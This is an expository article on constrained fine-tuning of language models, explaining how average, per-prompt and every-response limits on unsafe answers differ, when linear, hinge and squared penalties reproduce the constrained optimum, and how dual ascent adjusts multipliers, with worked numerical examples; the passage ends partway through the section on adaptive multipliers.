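# Penalty Design and Constraint Satisfaction in Language Model Fine-Tuning

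## What it means for a fine-tuned language model to satisfy a constraint

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task, such as answering customers' questions or solving mathematics problems. Developers usually want the model to score better on the task while staying within some limit on unsafe answers, length or format. Penalty design is the choice of how to write such a limit into the training objective, the quantity that training increases. The usual method subtracts a penalty for breaking the limit from the task score, and a coefficient sets the penalty's weight. The theory comes from constrained optimization, the mathematics of maximizing one quantity while keeping others within bounds.

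Suppose a company trains an assistant to be helpful, with the restriction that at most 1% of prompts may receive an unsafe answer. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), the assistant is a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a rule that gives every response $y$ a probability for every prompt $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ measures how helpful a response is. A *cost* $c(x,y)$ measures how far it breaks the requirement, and here it equals 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for any other. The *threshold* $d$ is the highest average cost that the company allows, in this case 0.01. The constrained problem is then

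$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives to them. A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, however unhelpful it may be. An assistant that refuses everything is feasible here.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this formulation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences. It used one such model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The harm scores are negative for harmless responses and positive for harmful ones, but they vary in size, so an average of zero does not correspond to any particular rate of harmful responses. If each response is instead scored 1 when it violates the constraint and 0 when it doesn't, the average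 is the violation rate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) used 0/1 scores so that a developer can state the threshold as a percentage.

A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether a response earns reward or breaks the constraint, for example by being unsafe. Training relies only on these decisions to judge responses, so the verifier's errors change which constraint training enforces.

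### How reinforcement learning changes the model

In each round of training, the current policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model or verifier scores them. The algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*, then adjusts the parameters to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The size of an advantage determines how strong this effect is.

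Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used version of this procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each response with the others in its group. If the rewards in a group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a response with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

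$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful response gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. When all responses in a group earn the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for improving the model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) addresses the wasted computation by collecting samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updating the model only once the buffer is full.

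Most such training also includes *KL regularization*, a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. DeepSeek's researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question. They added the KL penalty directly to the training loss, outside the advantage formula. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for unsafe answers from the reward instead, so the advantage formula divides it by the standard deviation, which changes its effective size.

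Adding the KL term changes the objective to $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}$ and leaves the constraint unchanged. The KL term keeps the model near its starting point, which helps with safety only as far as the starting point was safe, so the term is not itself a safety limit.

### Limits on the average, on each prompt and on every response

A limit on unsafe answers can mean several things. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ unsafely.

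- The *average limit* requires that the mean of $p(x)$ over all prompts is at most $d$. This is the constraint in the problem above.
- The *per-prompt limit* requires $p(x) \le d$ for every prompt.
- The *every-response limit* allows no violation at all: $p(x) = 0$ for every prompt.

The table gives invented violation rates for three models on four equally common prompts, with a threshold of 1%.

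| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Dose of a painkiller | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| How locks work | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Harmful request framed as fiction | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Average | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Average limit | met | met | met |
| Per-prompt limit | broken | met | met |
| Every-response limit | broken | broken | met |

Model A meets the average limit because its results on the three easy prompts offset its result on the fourth. A model that always answers one prompt in a hundred unsafely and the rest safely would also pass.

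An average limit still restricts how many prompts can have high violation rates. By Markov's inequality, if the average violation rate is 1%, at most 10% of prompts can have a rate of 10% or more, and at most 2% can have a rate of 50% or more. The average alone implies little more than this. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows this with a harm score that is slightly above a danger level $\tau$ on a fraction $\alpha$ of examples and zero on the rest. The average score is barely more than $\alpha\tau$, so it can meet any average limit $\mu$ larger than $\alpha\tau$ while a fraction $\alpha$ of examples remains above the danger level.

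Their remedy is a *chance constraint*, which allows at most a share $\alpha$ of safety examples to get worse by more than $\tau$. It is stricter than a limit on the average but looser than a per-prompt limit. Their main experiments use an $\alpha$ of 5%. They measure how much the model's probability of giving a stored safe answer falls, which is easier to compute than the rate of unsafe answers in fresh samples but is only a proxy for it.

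A constraint on the average is weaker still when costs are graded, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their smallest example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is below the threshold of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They also found the effect in a real model, whose average cost was under the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

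Many methods constrain an average over responses because stricter limits are harder to enforce in training. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every response, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also constrain the average, and argue that a worst-case requirement over all responses would make training brittle. A limit for each prompt is more practical than one for every response, but it requires a more complex algorithm. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, require the probability of a refusal to reach a set level on each harmful prompt. Their method keeps a separate *multiplier*, a coefficient that the algorithm adjusts during training, for every training example, whereas a single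 average constraint needs only one.

An ordinary language model cannot literally satisfy the every-response limit, because it computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) relies on this property in its proofs. So if a prompt has any unsafe response, the model gives that response some probability, perhaps a minute one. Only a filter that removes responses or words at the time of use can bring the probability to zero. Model C in the table is therefore an idealization.

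### The optimum, the delivered model and new prompts

Guarantees differ in which policies they cover, as well as in how strong a limit they set. Many theorems concern the *optimum* of an objective, the best policy that exists for it. Pandit and colleagues, for example, prove that an optimal policy for their penalized objective exceeds the threshold by no more than a chosen margin if the coefficient is large enough. The theorem does not cover policies that fall short of the optimum, and gradient-based training of a large neural network is not generally guaranteed to reach it.

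A company deploys the *delivered model*, which is ordinarily the last iterate, the model at the end of training. For algorithms that adjust the policy and a multiplier together, the standard theory bounds an average over all the models produced during training, and nobody deploys that average. Li and colleagues point out that this bound is often not enough for safety training, because the model may still be swinging between too many violations and too few when training ends.

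Even a delivered model that meets the limit on its training prompts may break it on new prompts. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) defines success as learning, with high probability over the choice of training data, a model that is approximately optimal and approximately feasible on new data. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to constraints that must hold at every data point. "Approximately feasible" then means that the constraint holds on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of new data, so the guarantee allows some violations on new prompts even if the developer requires the constraint to hold on every training prompt.

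Developers can obtain a guarantee about the delivered model by testing it before release. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) set aside part of the data and train on the rest. They then use the reserved data to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is within the threshold, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". The chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. This guarantee is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the optimizer behaved. It does assume that the test average is approximately normal and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. The limit also applies only to average cost, as measured by a learned cost model.

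The distinction matters in work by Girgis and colleagues, who trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes under constraints that included a 1% limit on leaving the drivable area. Routes from their preferred method left the area about 7% of the time on test scenes recorded from real driving and about 17% of the time on synthetic scenes. The test scenes were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so these figures cannot separate two possible causes, imperfect training and a change in the inputs.

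### Three penalties

To train with ordinary gradient methods, developers replace the constraint with a term that they subtract from the reward. In this term, $C$ is the average cost and $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

The **linear penalty** is $\lambda C$. It charges for all cost, whether or not the threshold is exceeded.

The **hinge penalty** is $\lambda \max(C - d,\, 0)$. It is zero when $C$ is at or below the threshold $d$, and it grows by $\lambda$ for each unit of $C$ above $d$.

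The **squared penalty** is $\lambda \max(C - d,\, 0)^2$. It also applies only when $C$ exceeds $d$, but it is very small for a small excess and grows steeply as the excess increases.

The same coefficient can produce very different penalties under different formulas. With a threshold of 1% and a coefficient of 10, a model with a violation rate of 0.5% has a linear penalty of 0.05, while its hinge and squared penalties are zero. At a rate of 3%, the linear penalty is 0.30, the hinge penalty is 0.20 and the squared penalty is 0.004.

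Many papers write the linear penalty as $\lambda(C - d)$. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the $\lambda d$ term is a constant, so the threshold $d$ does not affect which policy is best. The developer therefore has to find a coefficient that produces the desired rate by trial and error. The threshold does have an effect when an algorithm uses it to adjust $\lambda$ during training.

The effect of a hinge penalty depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. Pandit and colleagues apply it to the average cost, while Peng and colleagues apply it to each response's cost and then average the results. In the example with costs of −10 and 5 and a threshold of zero, the hinge on the average is zero and the average of the hinges is 2.5, so only the per-response hinge penalizes the unsafe answer. But with costs of 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1%, the per-response hinge is 0.99 for every violation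 and zero otherwise, so the average penalty is again linear in the violation rate, without the 1% allowance.

None of these penalties rules out violations. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a hinge penalty to preserve some of a model's preferences between words during fine-tuning, and they state that a finite coefficient permits residual violations. Under certain conditions, however, the penalized problem has the same optimum as the constrained one even with a finite coefficient, and the penalty is then called *exact*.

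### Kinds of evidence

Theorems establish what is true of an optimum, or of a sequence of updates, under stated assumptions. They are the only evidence here that covers every case meeting those assumptions, but they do not show whether a particular training run meets them.

Calculations and controlled tests isolate one mechanism at a time. For example, Girgis and colleagues studied reward normalization in a simulated 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava no more than 1% of the time. Small tests like this can show that an effect exists and why, but the effect's size may differ in a large language model.

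Verifier audits compare a verifier's decisions with more trustworthy labels. Pandit and colleagues report that their cost model matched human safety judgments about 92% of the time. This leaves considerable uncertainty about whether a model meets a 1% limit on violations, because the roughly 8% disagreement rate is several times the limit.

Fine-tuning runs measure the delivered model itself. They are most informative when a program can exactly measure the constrained quantity, such as response length. For safety, the reported violation rate is only as reliable as the verifier that counted the violations.

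## Theorems on fixed penalties: when a finite coefficient is enough

With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses the coefficient before training and does not change it during training. The shape of the penalty mostly determines whether this can reproduce the constrained optimum, which is the best policy within the limit. A hinge penalty can reproduce it with a finite coefficient under fairly mild conditions. A linear penalty can do so for some problems, but usually only if the coefficient is exactly right. A squared penalty leaves a small violation whenever meeting the limit lowers the achievable reward.

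The formulas below follow the usual convention in optimization theory of minimizing a function $f(x)$, such as the negative of the average reward. The constraint is $g(x) \le 0$, where $g(x)$ could be the average cost minus the threshold. Here $x$ stands for whatever the optimizer can change, such as the model's parameters, and no longer for a prompt. The excess over the threshold is $[g(x)]_+ = \max(g(x), 0)$.

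### The exact penalty theorem

Suppose that $x^*$ is feasible and that some finite multiplier $\lambda^* \ge 0$ satisfies

$$\lambda^* g(x^*) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) + \lambda^* g(x) \ge f(x^*) \ \text{ for every } x.$$

The equation makes the multiplier zero if the constraint is slack at $x^*$. The inequality means that the multiplier *supports* the optimum globally, so if every unit of excess adds $\lambda^*$ to the objective and every unit of slack subtracts $\lambda^*$, no point has a lower objective value than $x^*$. Under these conditions, for any coefficient $c > \lambda^*$, the minimizers of $f(x) + c\,[g(x)]_+$ are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

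The proof is short. Since $\lambda^*$ is not negative, $\lambda^* g(x) \le \lambda^* [g(x)]_+$, and therefore

$$f(x) + c\,[g(x)]_+ \;\ge\; f(x) + \lambda^* g(x) + (c - \lambda^*)[g(x)]_+ \;\ge\; f(x^*) + (c - \lambda^*)[g(x)]_+.$$

At $x^*$ the penalty is zero, so the penalized objective equals $f(x^*)$. At any point that breaks the constraint, the last term is positive, so the penalized objective is strictly larger than $f(x^*)$. Every minimizer is therefore feasible. The penalty is zero at all feasible points, so minimizing the penalized objective over these points is the same as minimizing $f$.

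In an appendix to their work on preserving a model's word preferences, Wang and colleagues prove this version for any number of constraints. In their penalty, each constraint's weight times the overall coefficient must exceed that constraint's multiplier. Averaging a penalty over many constraints gives each one only a small share of the coefficient.

The coefficient has to be strictly larger than the multiplier. For example, minimizing $-x$ subject to $x \le 0$ has the solution 0 and the multiplier 1. With a coefficient of exactly 1, the penalized objective is zero at every positive $x$, so every point that violates the constraint ties with the solution.

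### Where the result comes from

The idea is older than nonlinear optimization. In the big-M method of linear programming, the solver adds artificial variables that let it start from a point outside the constraints, and penalizes them heavily enough that they end at zero. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, finds the method in a 1953 textbook by Charnes, Cooper and Henderson. Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill (1967), in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, extended the idea to convex problems, in which the objective and the constraints are bowl-shaped or flat, so every local minimum is global. Zangwill showed that such a problem reduces to a single unconstrained problem or, at most, a finite sequence of them.

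Zangwill also gave a sufficient coefficient that does not require the multiplier. It uses a point $x_1$ that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is the Slater condition. The coefficient must exceed $f(x_1) - f(x^*) + 1$ divided by the smallest slack at $x_1$. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, showed that the multiplier itself is a smaller threshold. For a single constraint, putting $x_1$ into the support inequality gives

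$$\lambda^* \le \frac{f(x_1) - f(x^*)}{-g(x_1)}.$$

A model that refuses every request might earn an average reward of 0.2 with no violations. If the violation limit is 1%, the best model within it earns 0.7, and the problem meets the theorem's conditions, then the multiplier is at most (0.7 − 0.2)/0.01 = 50, while Zangwill's formula gives a coefficient of 150. The developer doesn't know the 0.7 in advance but can replace it with an upper bound. If no reward exceeds 1, any coefficient above (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80 is enough. Tight limits can require large coefficients because, when costs cannot be negative, the slack in the denominator is at most the limit itself.

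Pietrzykowski extended the theory to nonconvex problems in 1969, but with a weaker conclusion. The constrained solution becomes a *local* minimum of the penalized objective, so no nearby point has a lower value, but a distant one might. Bertsekas asked which shapes of penalty work in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a penalty method to be exact* (1975). According to Burke, the penalty's slope where a violation begins must be at least the multiplier for convex problems, and if it is larger, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions.

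*Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) brought many of these results together. Its penalties combine the excesses over several limits into one number, then apply a function whose slope must be positive where violation begins. A hinge plus a square meets this condition, but a square alone does not, because its slope there is zero.

Their thresholds for the coefficient also depend on how a developer combines several limits. Suppose two constraints have multipliers of 0.5 and 2. If the penalty adds the two excesses, a common coefficient must exceed 2, the larger multiplier. If it counts only the larger excess, the coefficient must exceed 2.5, the sum of the multipliers.

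### Three penalties on one example

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints in place of fixed penalties, and they illustrate this with a problem in one variable, adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. With a limit of 0.6 it reads

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le 0.6.$$

As $x$ rises, the objective $\cos x$ falls and the constraint function $\sin x$ grows, so the best feasible point is the largest one allowed, $x^* = \arcsin 0.6 \approx 0.644$, where the objective is 0.8. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective improves as the limit loosens. At $x^*$ the objective falls at a rate of 0.6 and the constraint function rises at a rate of 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

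A *linear penalty* gives the objective $\cos x + c \sin x$, which curves downward across the whole interval, so its minimum lies at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any coefficient below 1 therefore leads to $\pi/2$, where the cost is highest, and any above 1 leads to 0, where the cost is zero but $\cos x$ is at its worst. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. No coefficient, including the multiplier 0.75, selects $x^*$.

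A *hinge penalty* leaves the objective unchanged up to $x^*$ and adds $c(\sin x - 0.6)$ beyond it. Just past $x^*$, the penalized objective has slope $-0.6 + 0.8c$, so $x^*$ is a local minimum when $c$ exceeds 0.75. The penalized objective is 0.8 at $x^*$ and $0.4c$ at the far end, $\pi/2$, so $x^*$ is the global minimum only when $c$ exceeds 2.

For a *squared penalty*, it is convenient to write the coefficient as $\rho/2$. The objective beyond $x^*$ becomes $\cos x + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\sin x - 0.6)^2$. Setting its slope to zero gives

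$$\rho\,(\sin x - 0.6) = \tan x.$$

Near $x^*$ the right-hand side is close to the multiplier, 0.75, so the excess is roughly $0.75/\rho$. With $\rho = 100$ the exact excess is 0.0077. Multiplying $\rho$ by ten divides the excess by about ten, but no finite $\rho$ removes it.

| Penalty | Coefficient | Global minimum: $\sin x$ | Global minimum: $\cos x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
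| Linear | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Squared | $\rho = 100$ | 0.6077 | 0.794 |
| Squared | $\rho = 1000$ | 0.6008 | 0.799 |

A developer who knew the multiplier could tighten the limit in advance to offset the excess that the squared penalty allows. With $\rho = 100$ and a limit of 0.5925 in the formula, the solution exceeds that limit by 0.0075 and is exactly 0.6. Methods that adjust a multiplier during training arrive at such a correction gradually.

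### What the assumptions do

The example does not satisfy the conditions of the theorem. A supporting multiplier would need $\cos x + \lambda(\sin x - 0.6) \ge 0.8$ everywhere. At $x = 0$ this requires $\lambda \le 1/3$ and at $x = \pi/2$ it requires $\lambda \ge 2$, so no supporting multiplier exists. Yet the hinge penalty is exact for coefficients above 2. Global support is sufficient for exactness but not necessary, because it requires the inequality to hold at feasible points too, where the hinge penalty is zero.

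A weaker condition is enough. Let $V(u)$ be the lowest objective attainable when the limit loosens by $u$. A point with excess $u$ has a penalized value of at least $V(u) + cu$, so no violation beats the constrained optimum if

$$\frac{V(0) - V(u)}{u} \le c \quad \text{for every } u > 0.$$

The coefficient must be at least the highest average gain per unit of violation, over violations of every size. In a convex problem, the first unit of violation always gains the most, so the multiplier determines the required coefficient. Without convexity, a large violation can gain more per unit than a small one. In the example, tiny violations gain 0.75 per unit, but the largest possible violation, from 0.6 to 1, gains 0.8 for an excess of 0.4, which is 2 per unit.

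A finite coefficient is enough only if the gain per unit of violation stays bounded as the violation shrinks to zero. Optimization theorists call this property *calmness*. Burke's central theorem is that a constrained solution is calm if and only if it is a local minimum of the hinge-penalized objective for some finite coefficient.

Han and Mangasarian give a problem for which no finite coefficient is enough: minimize $x_1$ subject to $x_1^2 - x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1^2 + x_2 \le 0$. Adding the two constraints shows that $x_1$ must be zero, so the origin is the only feasible point. With $x_2$ held at zero, the hinge-penalized objective is $x_1 + 2c x_1^2$, which has its minimum at $x_1 = -1/(4c)$. A small step from the origin toward negative $x_1$ lowers the original objective in proportion to the step but adds a penalty proportional only to its square, so some violation lowers the penalized objective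 at every finite coefficient.

Loosening both limits by 0.0001 makes the problem calm, although the two multipliers then add up to 50. More generally, Burke reports that if the problem stays solvable for all thresholds near the chosen one, it is calm for almost all of them.

Checking calmness directly requires knowing the solution, so theorists use conditions on the constraints, called constraint qualifications, that guarantee it. Han and Mangasarian require some direction in which every inequality that is tight at the solution improves at a nonzero rate. In the cosine example, lowering $x$ is such a direction. Their counterexample has none, because changing $x_2$ improves one constraint but worsens the other, and $x_1^2$ is flat at zero. A limit set exactly at the lowest cost a model can reach usually fails this condition too, since a smooth cost is flat at its minimum.

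Bertsekas and Koksal (2000), in *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*, later found a single condition, which they named pseudonormality, that covers the standard constraint qualifications and implies an exact penalty. Linear constraints satisfy it automatically.

**Global minimization.** The theorem concerns the global minimum of the penalized objective, but training may stop at another point. In the cosine example, $\pi/2$ remains a local minimum of the hinge-penalized objective at every coefficient $c$. The cost $\sin x$ is flat there, so the penalty does not push $x$ back towards the limit, while the objective still improves as $x$ rises. Gradient descent in small steps ends at $\pi/2$ from any starting point above $\arctan c$. With a coefficient of 3, this threshold is 1.25, and runs that start above it end with a cost of 1 against a limit of 0.6. A coefficient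 of 10 raises the threshold to 1.47, which shrinks the bad region without removing it. A good starting point can therefore matter as much as the coefficient.

Han and Mangasarian prove a result in the reverse direction, that a point solves the constrained problem if it minimizes the penalized objective for every sufficiently large coefficient. But the minimum must be over a set that includes a feasible point, and the points close to $\pi/2$ are all infeasible. Mangasarian later showed that for convex problems a single coefficient above the threshold is enough. This is closer to practice, where a developer minimizes with one coefficient at a time.

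### Why the kink helps and hurts

At the constrained optimum, violating the constraint slightly would still improve the objective, at a rate per unit of violation equal to the multiplier. The slope of a hinge penalty jumps from zero to $c$ at the threshold. If $c$ exceeds the multiplier, the penalty outweighs the improvement and the solution stays exactly at the threshold, so a whole range of coefficients gives the same answer. A squared penalty has zero slope at the threshold, so the solution moves into violation until $\rho$ times the excess equals the multiplier.

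The same jump in slope keeps gradient descent with a fixed step size from settling at the limit, because each step uses the slope from only one side and the two slopes never cancel. In the cosine example with a coefficient of 3 and a step size of 0.01, each step raises $x$ by about 0.006 below the limit and lowers it by about 0.018 above the limit. The iterates climb for three steps, drop for one, and repeat this pattern indefinitely. About a quarter of them violate the constraint, a fraction equal to the multiplier divided by the coefficient, and the excess is never more than 0.005.

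With a coefficient of 30, violations are rarer, but each drop takes $\sin x$ down to about 0.40, and climbing back takes nearly 50 steps. Depending on when training stops, the final model could be slightly over the limit or far below it, with a worse objective than necessary. A coefficient that is far too large therefore leaves the optimum unchanged but makes it considerably harder for training to settle there. Smaller steps towards the end of training reduce the swings.

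The curvature of a squared penalty grows with $\rho$, which forces smaller steps. In the example, the largest stable step near the solution is about 0.03 at $\rho = 100$ and about 0.003 at $\rho = 1000$. Cutting the excess tenfold by raising $\rho$ therefore requires steps about ten times smaller.

Burke describes the use of kinked penalties in algorithms as a long-running controversy. One complaint is the Maratos effect, in which the kink prevents an algorithm from converging rapidly near the solution. It mainly affects Newton-type methods, which are faster near a solution than the gradient methods that train language models. Some researchers responded by correcting the algorithm's steps, and others built differentiable exact penalties.

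### The case against fixed weighted sums

Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed weighted-sum penalization, their term for the linear penalty with a constant coefficient. They argue that it is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They accept penalties for soft preferences, regularizers and quantities without a clear threshold.

The cosine example illustrates their mathematical objection. The linear penalty is justified in a convex problem because the constrained optimum minimizes the weighted sum when the coefficient equals the multiplier. Without convexity, there may be no coefficient at which the constrained optimum minimizes the weighted sum.

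The general reason is the shape of the trade-off curve, which plots the best attainable objective against the cost. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards this curve until it touches, and a straight line can't touch the inside of a dent. In the example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the ideal corner, so only its two ends are reachable. Ramirez and colleagues add that checking for such a dent near the chosen limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

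The practical objection is that finding the coefficient by trial and error can take many full training runs for a single limit. One experiment trained a small image classifier that had to keep at most 50% of its connections active. The search began with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, and then repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale. Five more runs, for a total of seven, gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within the experiment's tolerance of one percentage point.

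The seven runs are good evidence that using a coefficient to reach a target level is slow, but weaker evidence that missing on the safe side does much harm. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in every run, and the sparsest network did as well as the densest. A developer who only needed to be under 50% could have stopped after the second run, and the network that was accepted was slightly over the limit.

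Overshooting did reduce accuracy in their other experiment, where a linear classifier of 400 points had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 coefficients between 0 and 100. A coefficient of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. Letting the multiplier adapt produced a solution at the 70% limit with an accuracy of 84%. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a coefficient that works.

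Ramirez and colleagues' remaining objection concerns accountability. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check the model against, and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering the coefficient in a weighted sum also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like ordinary hyperparameter tuning because the sum specifies no level. They give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly better help, without anyone having recorded that trade.

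They also concede that moderate tuning of a fixed penalty often gives a serviceable model, and that constrained methods can oscillate or diverge and may need extra settings to prevent it. They acknowledge that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, but note that penalties offer no better protection.

### How much of this applies to a hinge

Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalty methods from the mathematical objection, since these methods penalize only the constraint violation, not the whole cost. The hinge on the average cost is one of these methods. In the cosine example, it recovers a point that no weighted sum can reach.

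The exemption does not cover a hinge applied to each response's 0/1 score before averaging, because that penalty is linear in the violation rate and therefore equivalent to a weighted sum.

A hinge penalty still needs tuning, but it is easier to tune than a weighted sum because its coefficient only has to be high enough, while a weighted sum's can also be too high. The developer can start low and double the hinge coefficient until the model meets the limit. One coefficient can also work for several limits. In the cosine problem, a hinge coefficient of 5 is globally exact for every limit up to 0.92.

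The 70% task suggests how much this could help. Its adaptive multiplier settled at 1.83, and six of the 20 coefficients on the grid are larger. All six overshot in the weighted sum, but each would make the 70% solution a local minimum if used as a hinge coefficient, provided the task meets the conditions of the local theorem. Ramirez and colleagues did not run this comparison, and with the largest coefficients the swings around the kink might well have spoiled the result.

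The developer still faces three difficulties. The necessary coefficient depends on the scale of the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten raises it tenfold. In nonconvex problems it can also be well above the multiplier, as the gap between 0.75 and 2 shows, so even a correct estimate of the multiplier may not be enough. And if a run ends with the constraint violated, the developer cannot easily tell whether the coefficient was too small, the optimizer stopped at a poor local minimum, or no model of that size can meet the limit.

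The hinge keeps the cost limit in the objective, where an auditor can read it and compare it with the delivered model's measured cost. The penalty on violations is still finite, so whether the limit holds depends on the coefficient. Lowering the coefficient does not change the optimum as long as it stays above the exact threshold. Below that threshold, the optimum violates the limit, and in a nonconvex problem the violation can appear abruptly. In the cosine example, lowering the coefficient from 2.1 to 1.9 raises the optimal cost from 0.6 to 1. An auditor would therefore want to see the coefficient and some argument that it is large enough, such as Mangasarian's bound for convex problems or the safety theorem of Pandit and colleagues, which allows the cost to exceed the limit by a chosen margin.

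## Theorems on adaptive multipliers and the augmented Lagrangian

A fixed hinge penalty works only if its coefficient is large enough, and the developer has to choose that coefficient without knowing the multiplier. Adaptive methods use the measured cost to adjust the coefficient during training. The simplest, dual ascent, tends to make the cost oscillate around the limit, and in nonconvex problems it can miss the solution. Adding a squared penalty to dual ascent fixes both problems near a solution, and the penalty's coefficient can stay moderate.

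### Dual ascent

In each round, dual ascent measures the average cost $C_t$ and changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess over the threshold $d$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(\lambda_t + \eta\,(C_t - d),\; 0\big).$$

It then trains the policy, for one gradient step or many, to increase the reward minus $\lambda_{t+1}$ times the cost. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier reacts, and the maximum with zero stops the multiplier from rewarding violations. The method adds little overhead because it stores one extra number per constraint and uses a cost that training has to measure anyway.

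In an invented example, the limit is a violation rate of 1%, and each extra percentage point of violations gains the model 2 units of reward, so the correct multiplier is 2. In each round, the multiplier changes by half the violation rate's excess over the limit, in percentage points. The violation rate then moves by half the difference between 2 and the new multiplier, rising if the multiplier is below 2 and falling if it is above, but the rate cannot go below zero.

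| Round | Multiplier | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 4.27 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.53 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 3.16 | 0.0% |
| 11 | 1.66 | 0.2% |
| 13 | 1.02 | 1.0% |
| 16 | 1.74 | 2.0% |
| 19 | 2.95 | 1.1% |
| 22 | 2.37 | 0.0% |

Violations raise the multiplier, and once it passes 2 the violation rate starts to fall. By round 5 the rate is below the limit, but the multiplier has reached 4.53, more than twice its correct value. The multiplier falls only while the rate is below the limit, so the policy stays at zero violations for several rounds and earns less reward than the limit allows. Violations return when the multiplier drops below 2, and by then it is too low to hold them at 1%. The rate then swings between about 0% and 2%, with a period of roughly 12 rounds.

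The swings occur because the multiplier is a running total of past excesses. It peaks just as the violation disappears, when the policy needs the least additional pressure. In this example, the reward is linear in the violation rate, so nothing damps the swings. They would gradually shrink if each further violation gained less reward than the one before.

The running total does provide one guarantee. If the multiplier starts at zero, every round adds at least $\eta(C_t - d)$ to it, so after $T$ rounds

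$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (C_t - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T}{\eta\, T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the whole run therefore shrinks towards zero or below. This holds without convexity and even if the policy step is poor. But the result does not apply to the last iterate. In the example, a developer who stopped at round 16 would ship a model with twice the permitted violations.

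### Solutions that dual ascent cannot reach

Oscillation slows training and makes the last iterate unreliable. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a second, more serious limitation. Dual ascent trains the policy on the *Lagrangian*, the objective plus the multiplier times the constraint function. This is a linear penalty with an adjustable coefficient, so in nonconvex problems it has the same weakness as a fixed linear penalty.

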